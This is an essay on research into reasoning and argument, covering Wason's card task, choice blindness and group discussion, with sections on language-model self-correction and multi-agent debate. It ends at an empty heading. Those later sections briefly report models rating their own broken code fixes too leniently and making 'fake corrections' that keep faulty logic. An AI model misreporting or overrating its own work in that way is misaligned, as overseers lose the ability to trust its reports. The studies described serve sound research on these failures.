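In the first experiment, 44 students answered questions about how strong and changeable their emotions were, and learned whether they counted as high or low in "emotional lability". They then read about a supposed study of monks and rabbis. Some had to test the hypothesis that everyone in the study with high emotional lability had died early, and others tested the same hypothesis about low emotional lability. To do this, they chose two of four cards, which showed high lability, low lability, an early death and a late death. For the hypothesis about high lability,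 the right cards are high lability and late death.

When the hypothesis implied that the students themselves might die young, 46% chose the right cards, compared with 10% when it was about the other group. The hypothesis was the same for the students it threatened and those it didn't, so its wording cannot explain the difference.

In the second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes. A woman, for example, might have to test the claim that all women are bad drivers. Students could choose as many cards as they liked, as in Wason's original. Among those testing a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% got the answer right. The rate was 16% for negative stereotypes about other groups, 14% for positive ones about the student's own group and 20% for positive ones about other groups. Some of these conditions had few students (the 20% is two out of ten), but the difference between the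 first condition and the other three is large. It doesn't seem to come from knowing the stereotype better, because students did no better on positive stereotypes about their own group than on stereotypes about other groups.

Dawson and colleagues think the successful students thought something like "this can't be right" and looked for an exception, which happens to be the correct method in this task. They don't think that wanting a rule to be false makes people more logical in general, and they would not necessarily expect these students to do better on the next abstract puzzle. They also point out that simply wanting to get the right answer helps very little, since people paid for correct answers still mostly fail.

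### Unbelievable conclusions

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two statements about categories. Some are surprisingly hard. Mercier and Sperber mention one in which no C are B and all B are A. It follows that some A are not C, but fewer than 10% of people solve it. (It is easier to see with cats, birds and animals. No cats are birds and all birds are animals, so some animals are not cats.)

To check a conclusion, people should look for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Evans and colleagues found in 1999 that people rarely did this and mostly relied on the first situation that came to mind.

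They do look for such situations when the conclusion is absurd. Suppose that all fish live in water and all trout live in water. It doesn't follow that all trout are fish, but this is easy to overlook because all trout really are fish. The mistake is much easier to spot if the conclusion is that all fish are trout, which doesn't follow either. Psychologists call this belief bias, because people's judgement of the logic depends on whether they believe the conclusion.

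Mercier and Sperber cite experiments in which people given an unbelievable conclusion, such as "all fish are trout", tried to prove the opposite and did much better as a result. They spent no more time on these problems than on ones with believable conclusions, so Mercier and Sperber infer that disbelief changes the direction of people's reasoning but not the amount. The higher scores are weak evidence by themselves, since someone who rejected every absurd conclusion without thinking would also do well whenever the conclusion didn't follow. The finding that people tried to prove the opposite is stronger evidence.

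### Other explanations

One rival explanation is that people don't have enough working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird thinks people reason by imagining situations in which a statement is true, and limited memory leads them to imagine as few as possible. Given Wason's rule, they imagine a vowel with an even number. This situation doesn't include the 7, so they don't think of turning it over.

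Mercier and Sperber reply that people are good at finding counterexamples to claims they dislike, although the task is no less demanding. Mercier also discusses a puzzle that supports this point. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Checking the answer takes one addition, which puts very little strain on memory.

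The reply works against the claim that people can't look for counterexamples, but less well against the claim that looking takes effort, so people do it only when they have a special reason. About half of Dawson's threatened students still chose the wrong cards, so a lack of motivation clearly wasn't the only thing holding people back.

Mercier and Sperber agree that matching bias explains people's first choice of cards, but say that their own theory explains why people then defend it. In a 2006 version of Evans's theory, however, people accept their first idea if they can find a good enough justification, and they are equally satisfied with "this could prove the rule true" and "this could prove it false". This explains what Wason and Evans found without assuming that people are preparing to persuade anybody.

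Oaksford and Chater, who think people choose the cards likely to be most informative, can also explain the effect of adding "not". If the rule is that an A never has a 3 behind it, a 3 is well worth checking, because most numbers are not 3s. But Lucas notes that their theory doesn't easily explain why matching bias disappears when the cards state the negation openly, for example by showing "not 3" instead of a 7.

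Finally, people may trust their intuitions. Mercier and Sperber say that people do this in the 2-4-6 task, where nobody is arguing and so they don't reason. But nobody is arguing in the four-card problem either, and Mercier and Sperber say that people do reason there, in a biased way. The theory needs a way to predict which will happen, because otherwise almost any failure on a puzzle would fit it.

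Their predictions are also hard to reconcile as written. They write that true confirmation bias should occur only in argumentative situations, but later that finding it only in argumentative settings would count against their theory. Presumably the first statement also covers people who are alone but preparing to defend an opinion. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test on people reasoning alone, because an experimenter can't easily tell whether they are preparing for an argument.

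Dawson's results have the same limitation. Neither matching bias nor limited memory can explain by itself why the same rule was easier for the students it threatened. But the students wrote their answers on paper and had nobody to persuade. Dawson and colleagues suggest that people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they don't, and people can ask themselves either question without an audience. A student who wanted to convince her friends that she wouldn't die young would turn over the same cards as one who only wanted to reassure herself.

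## Experiments that disguise a reasoner's own argument as someone else's

The logic experiments show that people defend weak answers, but not whether they would accept equally weak reasoning from someone else. If people accept their own argument and reject a stranger's, the stranger's may have been worse, so experimenters need people to judge the same argument both as its author and as an outsider. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues found a way to do this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2015). Mercier expects people to judge their own arguments less strictly than other people's, which he and his three coauthors call selective laziness.

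### Crediting people's arguments to a stranger

The method is based on research into choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and his colleagues asked people to choose between faces and then secretly switched their choices. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made.

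Trouche and colleagues recruited 237 people in the United States online and gave them five syllogisms, each with an unstated premise. For example, participants might be told that none of the apples in a shop are organic and asked what follows about the shop's fruit. The unstated premise is that apples are fruit, so some of the fruit is not organic, but it is tempting to conclude that none of it is. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and wrote down their reasons.

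They then saw all five problems again. Each time, the screen showed their earlier answer alongside a different answer with an argument for it, supposedly from another participant. They could then change their minds. For four of the problems, the experimenters had written the argument themselves. For the other one, they switched the answers. A woman who had said that none of the fruit was organic would now read that she had said some of it was not, and that another participant had said none of it was, for the reasons she herself had typed a few minutes earlier. If a participant's original answer was right, the experimenters told them they had given the most common wrong one.

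Afterwards, Trouche and colleagues described the trick to participants, and 53% said they had noticed it. Only about a third of these could say which problem it affected, so some may not have noticed, but to be safe the researchers left them all out of the main analysis. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer they believed was theirs. These participants rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers (42 of 64) and 41% of the arguments for right answers (18 of 44). The share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

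### Adding a quick first answer

People might have done better the second time just because they had already seen the problem. The first experiment also couldn't show how carefully people checked their arguments while writing them, since someone can get the right answer by intuition and add the reasons later.

In a second experiment, 174 people first gave a fast, intuitive answer to each problem. They then saw each problem again, wrote an argument for their answer, and could change that answer. Finally, the experimenters repeated the switch on one problem.

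| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument* | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was wrong* | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was right* | 41% | 43% |
| Had the right answer before the switch* | 41% | 43% |
| Had the right answer after it* | 62% | 64% |

*Among people who said they had not noticed.

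Seeing the problem again while writing an argument didn't help. On the problem that the experimenters later switched, 23 people changed their intuitive answer and 141 kept it. People abandoned 13% of the right answers and 17% of the wrong ones, not a significant difference. (The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 5%, without explaining why, but people weren't clearly better at dropping wrong answers on either figure.) So people could not tell their good arguments from their bad ones while writing them, but did rather better a few minutes later, when they thought the same arguments were a stranger's.

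The experimenters also wondered whether people were hiding that they had noticed, for fear of losing their 70 cents. They promised half the participants payment regardless of what they said, and this made almost no difference.

### Loyalty, attention and disagreement

The 56% is hard to interpret because participants had to choose between a stranger's answer and one they believed they had given themselves. Some may have kept "their" answer out of loyalty, without thinking much about the argument. If four in ten people always kept the answer labeled as theirs, that would explain nearly all of the 41% rejection rate for arguments supporting right answers. But this loyalty would lead people to reject arguments for wrong answers equally often, and they rejected 66% of those. The 25-point gap is therefore better evidence than the 56%, because it shows that participants were distinguishing right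 answers from wrong ones.

Discover magazine's article on the study, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, points out that the people who noticed the switch tended to be good at the logic problems, so those who remained may not have been paying much attention. In the first experiment, 64% of people with the right answer noticed, compared with 41% of people with the wrong one. Inattention can't explain why people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, because people who weren't reading would reject both equally. But the loss of many of the more careful reasoners does limit the result. Some of the remaining right answers were probably lucky guesses with poor reasons attached, which would raise the rejection rate for right answers and make the difference look smaller than it should.

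People may also have rejected the disguised argument without finding any fault in it. Anyone whose first answer was wrong now saw the right answer on the screen, labelled as their own, and may have recognised that it was right.

A more basic problem is that the switch both credited the argument to a stranger and made people think they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues suspect that disagreement makes people careful, and that people are as lax about a stranger's argument as about their own if they agree with its conclusion. Mercier and Sperber similarly predict that respect for a speaker affects how hard people try to understand an argument, but not what they conclude from a given amount of effort. When Mercier and two colleagues attributed equally strong arguments to highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, people seemed to evaluate them the same way. If this is right,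 people go easy on their own arguments mainly because they nearly always agree with them. An experiment could test this by crediting people's arguments to a stranger without changing the answers they believe they gave.

The second experiment replicated the first, but the same team ran it with the same puzzles, so the result needs testing by others and on other material. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the switching trick in a different task. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot responses, and on some trials Wu asked them to justify the one they had rejected. They missed 91% of the switches. But some people who missed a switch gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered more than they reported. If the same was true of Trouche's participants, some who seemed fooled may have half-recognised their own arguments. Wu's experiment shows that choice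 blindness is easy to produce, but it does not test selective laziness, because participants did not judge arguments they had written.

### Planting a mistake in a model's own answer

Researchers can run a similar experiment on a language model by editing the conversation it reads. Interest in this grew out of a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes a later survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which found that prompting alone had worked only on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

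A model that leaves a mistake uncorrected may be unable to detect it, or may be able to detect it but fail to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tried to distinguish these by planting the same mistake in two places. Suppose the question is what 1 + 1 is, and the planted answer is 3. In one version, the 3 appears in the model's response, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. In the other, the 3 is in the user's message, and the model replies. Tsui did this with trivial questions, school maths problems with planted reasoning errors, and harder problems with real errors from other models.

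Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot, and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the mistake is the model's) ÷ (accuracy when it is the user's).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is the user's and 20% of the time when the mistake is its own, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. Across 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%.

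Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these mistakes but didn't use it unless prompted. However, every item in the benchmark contains a mistake, so it can't show how often adding "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

Tsui's comparison differs from Trouche's in several ways. A model that finds an incorrect 3 in the user's message is starting a new reply, where it is natural to disagree, but a model that finds the 3 in its own response has to interrupt itself. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of whose mistake it is from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

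The models also hadn't made the planted mistakes themselves. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is far below the 66% of bad arguments that Trouche's participants rejected, but those participants had the right answer in front of them, while the models had to find it. Still, models apparently miss most of the mistakes they make in practice, even when the mistakes are presented as someone else's.

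### Why moving the mistake helps

Tsui attributes this to training data that rarely shows anyone correcting themselves. To turn a text predictor into an assistant, developers train it on example answers, which are usually polished. Tsui counted expressions such as "Wait", "Hold on" and "However" in several collections of these examples. In the ordinary collections, a typical answer contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, a typical answer contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

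Tsui then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,306 examples that included self-corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model became better at correcting mathematical mistakes even though almost none of the examples were about mathematics, which suggests that it had learned a general habit of correcting itself.

In this model and another of similar size, Tsui also compared the internal activity produced by a mistake in the user's message with that produced by the same mistake in the model's own output. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for a user's mistake made the models correct more of their own mistakes. "Wait" barely shifted the activity in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

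Later work supports part of this. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models flagged more errors when researchers presented a claim as someone else's than when researchers told the models to distrust themselves or simply repeated the claim. So a warning or a second look doesn't fully explain the benefit. But each setting had only 30 trials, and the researchers could not predict from a model's internal activity which errors it would correct.

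Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical theory, which is much less convincing. Their number ρ measures how much a small disturbance grows as the model writes, and they say that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also say that a word like "Wait" works if its strength, which cannot be negative, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But when ρ is above 1, this threshold is negative, so any word should work, whereas Tsui found that "But" and "However" worked less well than "Wait".

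### What has changed since 2023

Developers now train many models to reason at length, and Tsui found that these models have little or no blind spot. Some corrected mistakes in their own responses better than mistakes in the user's. *AhaPro* (2026) mentions SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves over several turns. Models can now sometimes improve their work by criticising it, even without outside feedback. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes this for planning problems, where voting among several critiques added nearly 5 percentage points. The general claim that models cannot correct themselves is therefore out of date.

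A model can still be a poor judge of its finished work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write fixes for real software problems and then rate how likely the fixes were to be correct. Sometimes a model rated its fix in the conversation where it had written it, and sometimes the researchers pasted the same fix into a new conversation, as if a user had supplied it. They then ran the software's tests to see which fixes worked.

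In the new conversation, models rated a working fix above a broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they rated the fix in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when they wrote and rated it in the same response, mainly because they gave broken fixes higher ratings. This result is closer to selective laziness than Tsui's is, because the models were judging work they had really done and were most lenient when it was wrong.

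Khullar and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and found some bias in all of them, though not on every task. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer about whether its code was harmful did not consistently reduce the bias. Reasoning models may therefore be good at catching mistakes as they write and still judge the finished work too leniently.

Models don't always catch slips either. *FoE* (2026) studied reasoning models that write several solutions in a row. When the researchers inserted a hint that something was wrong, the models mostly refused to change anything in later solutions or made fake corrections, altering some words but keeping the same faulty logic.

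Not every recent model overrates its own work. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored their own assessments of business risk lower than other models did. GPT-5.1's scores roughly matched those of human experts, and Claude's were slightly higher.

Tsui's test is difficult to run on the most advanced models, because most of their developers don't let outsiders write the beginning of a response. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few that allow it, had a blind spot of 41.4%. There is some evidence about how newer models react when someone else points out a mistake. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models, including Claude Fable 5, to guess which text a teenager had written, then revealed the answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. But admitting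 a mistake that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it, and the experiment did not test whether the models guessed better afterwards.

### Telling a model that an argument is its own

Trouche's trick depended on who people believed had written an argument. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who had written something hardly mattered. When they presented the same insecure code in a new conversation and said that the model had written it, that another model had, or nothing about its author, the ratings usually differed by less than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the model's own work was already in its turns of the conversation.

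Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, got a different result. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and showed it an argument for a wrong answer. Sometimes they also told the model that it had produced this argument itself when asked the same question earlier. Adding this claim made all seven models more likely to switch to the wrong answer, by 7.1 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1, with its reasoning mode turned off, switched 23.4% of the time without the claim and 30.4% with it.

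This looks like leniency towards one's own arguments, but the label identifying the model as the author could also have given it new evidence about the answer. A model that learns it once argued for B has some reason to doubt its present answer, A, just as you might if you found an old notebook in which you had reached the opposite conclusion.

The tendency to keep an earlier answer is easier to measure in models than in people, because researchers can hide a model's earlier answer from it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the model Gemma 3 about the latitudes of cities, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. The effect disappeared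 when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. If people behave similarly, this tendency could account for much of the 56% in Trouche's first experiment. But Gemma also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer.

### Lenient standards or missing examples

Trouche and colleagues think that laziness about one's own arguments may be useful, because waiting for a listener's objections takes less work than preparing for all of them. Tsui's explanation for models, which involves no such benefit, is that they learned from polished text and so rarely had a chance to learn what to do after writing something false.

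Researchers can test Tsui's explanation directly by training a model on the missing examples and seeing whether the blind spot shrinks. Nobody can retrain people this way, although psychologists can ask them to argue against themselves. But the explanation fits Khullar's results less well. The researchers asked those models for a rating, so the models didn't have to interrupt themselves, yet even reasoning models were too generous. Perhaps whatever made a broken fix seem right while the model was writing it still affects its rating, and a new conversation reduces that effect.

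People may also find a reason convincing partly because they have just thought of it and it is fresh in their mind, whether or not they expect to argue with anyone. Some models judge their own mistakes leniently even though they did not evolve to persuade others, so leniency alone is weak evidence that human reasoning evolved for argument.

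## Experiments on groups and models that argue

If people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own, a group should reason better than its members do alone, because members can reject each other's bad arguments. Mercier and Sperber see this as a division of cognitive labour. In Wason's card task, one person looks for reasons to turn over the 4, another looks for reasons to turn over the 7, and each judges the other's reasons, so neither has to search on both sides. This works only if they start with different opinions and usually accept the better argument.

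### The selection task in groups

In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil gave Wason's four-card problem to college students, some working alone and others in 20 groups of five or six. Half of the groups discussed the problem straight away, and the other half discussed it after each member had answered alone. Only 9% of the students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 70% of the groups that began with discussion and 80% of the groups whose members had answered first.

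Psychologists usually explain results like this by "truth wins", in which one member who understands the problem convinces everyone else. This can't be the whole explanation if only 10% of people can solve the problem alone, because only 41% of groups of five (1 − 0.9⁵) would then include a solver. For groups of six, the figure is 47%. Even if solvers always convinced their groups, 15 or more of 20 groups of six would succeed in only about one in a hundred experiments. For 80% of groups of five to succeed, about two thirds of the groups without a solver would have to find the answer together.

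The share of students who could have solved the task alone may be higher than 9%. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, give the individual success rate in Moshman and Geil's study as 10% to 20%. At 20%, about 67% of groups of five would contain a solver, which nearly explains the lower of the two group results. A modest error in the individual rate therefore greatly changes how much of the groups' success is left to explain.

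Members may also have had different parts of the answer. One student might see that the 4 can't break the rule while another wonders what is behind the 7. Together they can get to E and 7, which neither would have found alone. Or someone might notice a mistake only when trying to explain their choice to the others.

The 80% figure is also at the high end. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) lists two other comparisons on the selection task, in which success rose from 9% for individuals to 50% for groups, and from 20% to 63%. The benefit is still large. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on this task, and even psychologists of reasoning underestimated the groups.

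### Good arguments or confident people

A group might succeed because its members recognise a good argument, or because they follow whoever seems most confident and that person happens to be right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to separate these explanations, partly with this puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, though most people say there is no way to tell. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her, and he is married.

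In one experiment, people solved the puzzle online, said how confident they were, and read an earlier participant's written argument against their answer. The argument did not show how confident its author had been. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched to the right one, and nearly all of those could then explain it. None of the 19 people with the right answer switched. Confident people were no less likely to switch than others, and those who thought most highly of their own reasons were more likely to (46%, against 30% for the rest).

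To check whether the argument had persuaded people just because it sounded clever, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which really is impossible to tell. They then showed people the same argument for "yes", and only one of the 26 who had answered correctly changed their answer.

They also ran face-to-face discussions with groups of three to five students in Switzerland and groups of four or five French ten-year-olds. The children worked on three arithmetic problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In both experiments, an answer counted as right only if the person could justify it.

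| Problem | Groups that succeeded when at least one member was right beforehand | Groups that succeeded when no member was |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and Linda (adults) | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Children's problem A | 6 of 6 | 1 of 17 |
| Children's problem B | 8 of 9 | 6 of 14 |
| Children's problem C | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

Among the adults, the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In four of the 11 groups with a solver, the group adopted the solver's answer even though the solver was not its most confident member. The researchers excluded a twelfth group with a solver because it rejected "yes", arguing that widowers and people in civil unions might be neither "married" nor "not married". The exclusion is fair, but counting that group would change the result from 11 of 11 to 11 of 12.

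The adults then tried two new problems alone, one of which had "cannot be determined" as its answer, and 39% got both right. This matters because someone who had merely given in to a confident classmate would have been no better at solving the next problem.

Other experiments have found that confidence matters more. In 1997, Zarnoth and Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy maths problems. In 12 pairs the more confident member was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues suggest that in multiple-choice tests, some people with the right answer have only guessed it and so have no argument to offer. This is plausible, but it narrows the claim that "truth wins" to cases where the person who is right can also show why.

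### Discussing answers or just seeing them

People in a group also learn what the others think, and this alone might improve their answers. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) compared discussion with simply seeing other people's answers, using 226 first-year students in Lyon, divided into 12 groups of 11 to 25. The students sat in a grid and worked alone on a problem for about five minutes, writing down an answer every minute. In six groups they could then talk to their neighbours, and in the other six they could only look at their neighbours' answers. Each group did the Paul and Linda puzzle and the bat-and-ball problem.

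The right answer spread quickly when students could talk, even in a group where only 2 of 14 had it at first. When they could only look at each other's answers, the number of right answers rose no faster than when they had worked alone. In one of the groups that talked, nobody had the right answer to one problem at the start of the discussion, and still nobody had it at the end.

In a later experiment, Claidière and his coauthors told people how 50 earlier participants had supposedly answered the Paul and Linda puzzle. Some heard that 45 of the 50 had said "yes", and others heard that only 5 had. None of the roughly 60 people who had the usual wrong answer and saw only these numbers changed their mind. When the experimenters added an argument for each answer, 62% switched to "yes" if the majority supported it and 47% if the majority opposed it, but the difference was not significant.

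Authority had more effect. When the experimenters only announced that "yes" was correct, 39% of the people who had been wrong accepted it, compared with 78% when they also gave the argument. But only 7 of the 22 who accepted the announcement alone could give a full argument for it, so most of them would have had trouble convincing anyone else.

Claidière and colleagues passed an argument along a chain of eight "generations" of participants to see whether it would survive retelling. Participants who changed their minds wrote their own arguments, and the experimenters showed some of these to the next generation. The arguments stayed about equally persuasive throughout. However, the experimenters passed on only complete, correct arguments, so the experiment shows that people who understand an argument can repeat it well, but not that it would survive if people also repeated garbled versions.

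A simple model shows why hearing from several people matters. Suppose that 10% of each generation solves the problem unaided, and the others hear N arguments from randomly chosen members of the generation before. If at least one of the arguments is sound, they understand it and can repeat it with probability T. Nobody ever abandons the right answer. The share p who end up with a sound argument then settles where

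p = 0.1 + 0.9 × T × (1 − (1 − p)^N).

If T is 50% and people hear one argument each, p is about 18%. If they hear three, p is about 50%. With a single argument each, T would have to be about 90% for p to reach 50%. In a conversation, people can hear several arguments and ask about the parts they didn't follow, which may be why the students in Lyon convinced nearly everyone.

### Larger groups and online discussions

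Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, repeated the seating experiment with 1,958 visitors to science festivals in 11 French towns, in groups of 20 to about 200. After discussion, right answers rose from 12% to 84% on the Paul and Linda puzzle, and from 41% to 91% on a version of the bat-and-ball problem with a baguette and a sweet. No group kept thinking in silence for comparison, but the visitors had been improving much more slowly while they worked alone, and a few more minutes of that would hardly have taken them to 84%.

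Discussion also did better in this experiment than voting would have. Before the discussion, the right answer had a majority in only 2 of the 13 groups that worked on these two problems, so a vote would usually have chosen the wrong answer. Afterwards, the right answer had a majority in all 13.

The benefits were smaller on questions of fact. When groups discussed how many lifts the Empire State Building has (it has 73), the average person's error fell from 55 to 48. When they discussed how many goals were scored at the 2010 football World Cup (145), the average person's error fell from 96 to 52, but the average of everyone's guesses got no closer to the truth. People with wild guesses had moved towards the others, which reduced their own errors, but those errors had already cancelled out in the average.

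The largest collection of discussions of Wason's card task is *DeliData* (2021), which contains 500 online text chats. Groups had two to five members, 3.16 on average according to *What makes you change your mind?* (2022), and everyone answered before and after the chat. Performance improved in 64% of the groups. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) takes this as a sign that groups do more than spread their best member's answer. If 10% of people can solve the problem, only 27% of groups of three would contain a solver, which gives this interpretation some support. But a group can improve without solving the problem, for example if one member drops the 4 and nobody thinks of the 7, so the 64% can't be compared directly with Moshman and Geil's 80%.

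### Japan, Guatemala and Argentina

If reasoning evolved for argument, discussion should help people reason everywhere, including in cultures that discourage open disagreement. Boku, Yama and Mercier (2018), in *Robust Improvements on Reasoning Performance Following Discussion in Japan*, had Japanese participants work on a reasoning problem alone, then in small groups, then alone again, both immediately and after a delay. Every group with a member who had solved the problem alone agreed on the right answer. Most groups without such a member did too, unlike in Western experiments. Participants kept what they had learned when they worked alone again.

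Politeness can still affect what people say in front of each other. In another Japanese experiment, pairs discussed the weights of animals. Discussion improved the participants' estimates only when they later answered alone, perhaps because they had yielded to their partners to avoid conflict.

Castelain, Girotto and colleagues ran two studies with Maya people in Guatemala (*Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population*, 2016). Groups again did better than individuals. People working alone showed myside bias, and arguments for the right answer persuaded them more often than arguments for a wrong one. This is evidence against the idea that only people with a Western education benefit from arguing, but it doesn't settle whether the ability is innate or learned.

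In Argentina, Massolo and her colleagues had 119 students judge syllogisms alone and 120 judge them in groups of three to five. The groups were better than individuals at recognising valid arguments (81% right, against 68%), but no better at spotting invalid ones (70% against 74%), and they did worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. In a second study, the same students worked alone and then together, and again improved only on valid arguments.

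These differences are less certain than they appear from the statistics, because Massolo and colleagues counted each of the 120 students separately, although the members of a group gave a single shared answer. They had only 24 to 40 group results. But the pattern makes sense. When a conclusion is obviously true, probably nobody in the group doubts it, so nobody looks for a flaw in the argument.

### When discussion doesn't help

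The Argentinian result fits the prediction that groups need disagreement, and so does the group in Lyon that began and ended with no right answers. Groups of like-minded people may become more extreme. But initial disagreement is not always necessary. In the Swiss experiment, three groups found the right answer to the Paul and Linda puzzle although every member had started with the same wrong one. Most of the Japanese groups without a solver succeeded too. Disagreements may have arisen during the discussion, as Mercier and Sperber suggested about the Quakers, but the answers recorded before and after can't confirm this. These successes fit equally well with the simpler idea that explaining something to others helps people notice mistakes.

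Groups also need an answer that someone can demonstrate with knowledge the others share. Trouche and colleagues discuss an experiment by Levin and Druyan in which children's groups did worse after discussion. The problem required 13-year-olds to distinguish the speed of a moving object from the speed at which it turns, which they had presumably never learned to do. The children with the wrong answer may have had better arguments. Problem C, the exception in Trouche's own experiment, is harder to explain this way. It involves a stamp collector who buys and sells, and can be solved by adding and subtracting the sums. The children who got it right understood why, but they still lost the argument in five of the 13 groups.

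*Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* replaced discussion of Wason's task with competitive auctions, which gave participants conflicting incentives. Participants still learned as much as people in ordinary groups, and the improvement carried over to new problems. The study attributes this to information that participants picked up from one another and to feedback from their winnings. So people don't have to cooperate, as long as each of them profits from finding the right answer. This doesn't cover a salesman who profits when his customers get the answer wrong, since none of these group experiments included anyone with that incentive.

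### Whether bias can help a group learn

Myside bias is usually bad for an individual who wants the truth, but it could help a group by keeping an unpopular idea under consideration. Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor explored this with computer simulations in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024). For example, a group of doctors might be choosing between two treatments, one of which is slightly better. They each try the one they favour and share the results. If the better treatment happens to do badly at first, unbiased doctors may all abandon it and never learn that it was better. Doctors who tend to dismiss results that conflict with their beliefs will keep trying it for longer. In the simulations, a moderate bias helped groups find the better option, while a strong one could leave them permanently divided.

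These simulations are only partly relevant to the argumentative theory, because the simulated doctors are biased when they evaluate evidence. Mercier and Sperber think people are biased mainly when they produce arguments and are fairer when they evaluate them. A group whose members produce one-sided arguments but judge them fairly gets most of the benefit without the same risk of permanent division. Neither kind of result shows that the bias evolved because it helped groups.

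### Debates between language models

Researchers can set up similar discussions between language models. Du and colleagues introduced the usual method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several copies of a model answer a question separately, then each reads the others' answers and reasoning and may revise its own. After a few rounds, the copies were more accurate than a single model answering once.

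But choosing the most common of several answers also improves accuracy, without any debate. Choi, Zhu and Li compared the two in *Debate or Vote* (2025) and found that voting accounted for most of the benefit. They explained this with a mathematical model of debate in which a copy is as likely to be drawn away from the right answer as towards it, so its expected chance of being right stays the same from round to round. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) similarly found that several debate methods often failed to beat voting among answers from one model, even when the debates used more computation. Both studies relied largely on fairly small models, so they don't settle how much the strongest current models gain from debate.

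The opposite happened at the French science festivals, where discussion succeeded and voting would have failed. The results differ partly because of the choice of problems. Psychologists pick puzzles that most people get wrong but can easily understand once someone explains them, so the majority answer is unreliable. Benchmarks for models contain many questions that the model usually gets right, and voting works well on those.

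The other difference is how much the starting views vary. The festival visitors had different educations and ways of approaching a problem, while copies of one model differ only through the randomness in how it picks words, so they tend to make the same mistakes for the same reasons. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* found that debates went better when they mixed different models, as the theory would predict. Assigning each copy a different role, such as "critic" or "optimist", changes what it says but doesn't give it different knowledge.

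Models may also agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used the DeliData chats to compare groups of models with the people they were imitating, and found that the models reached more agreement. In a human group, agreement is a sign that an argument has persuaded someone. If models agree regardless of the arguments, their agreement is much weaker evidence of persuasion.

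### Dialogue inside a single chain of thought

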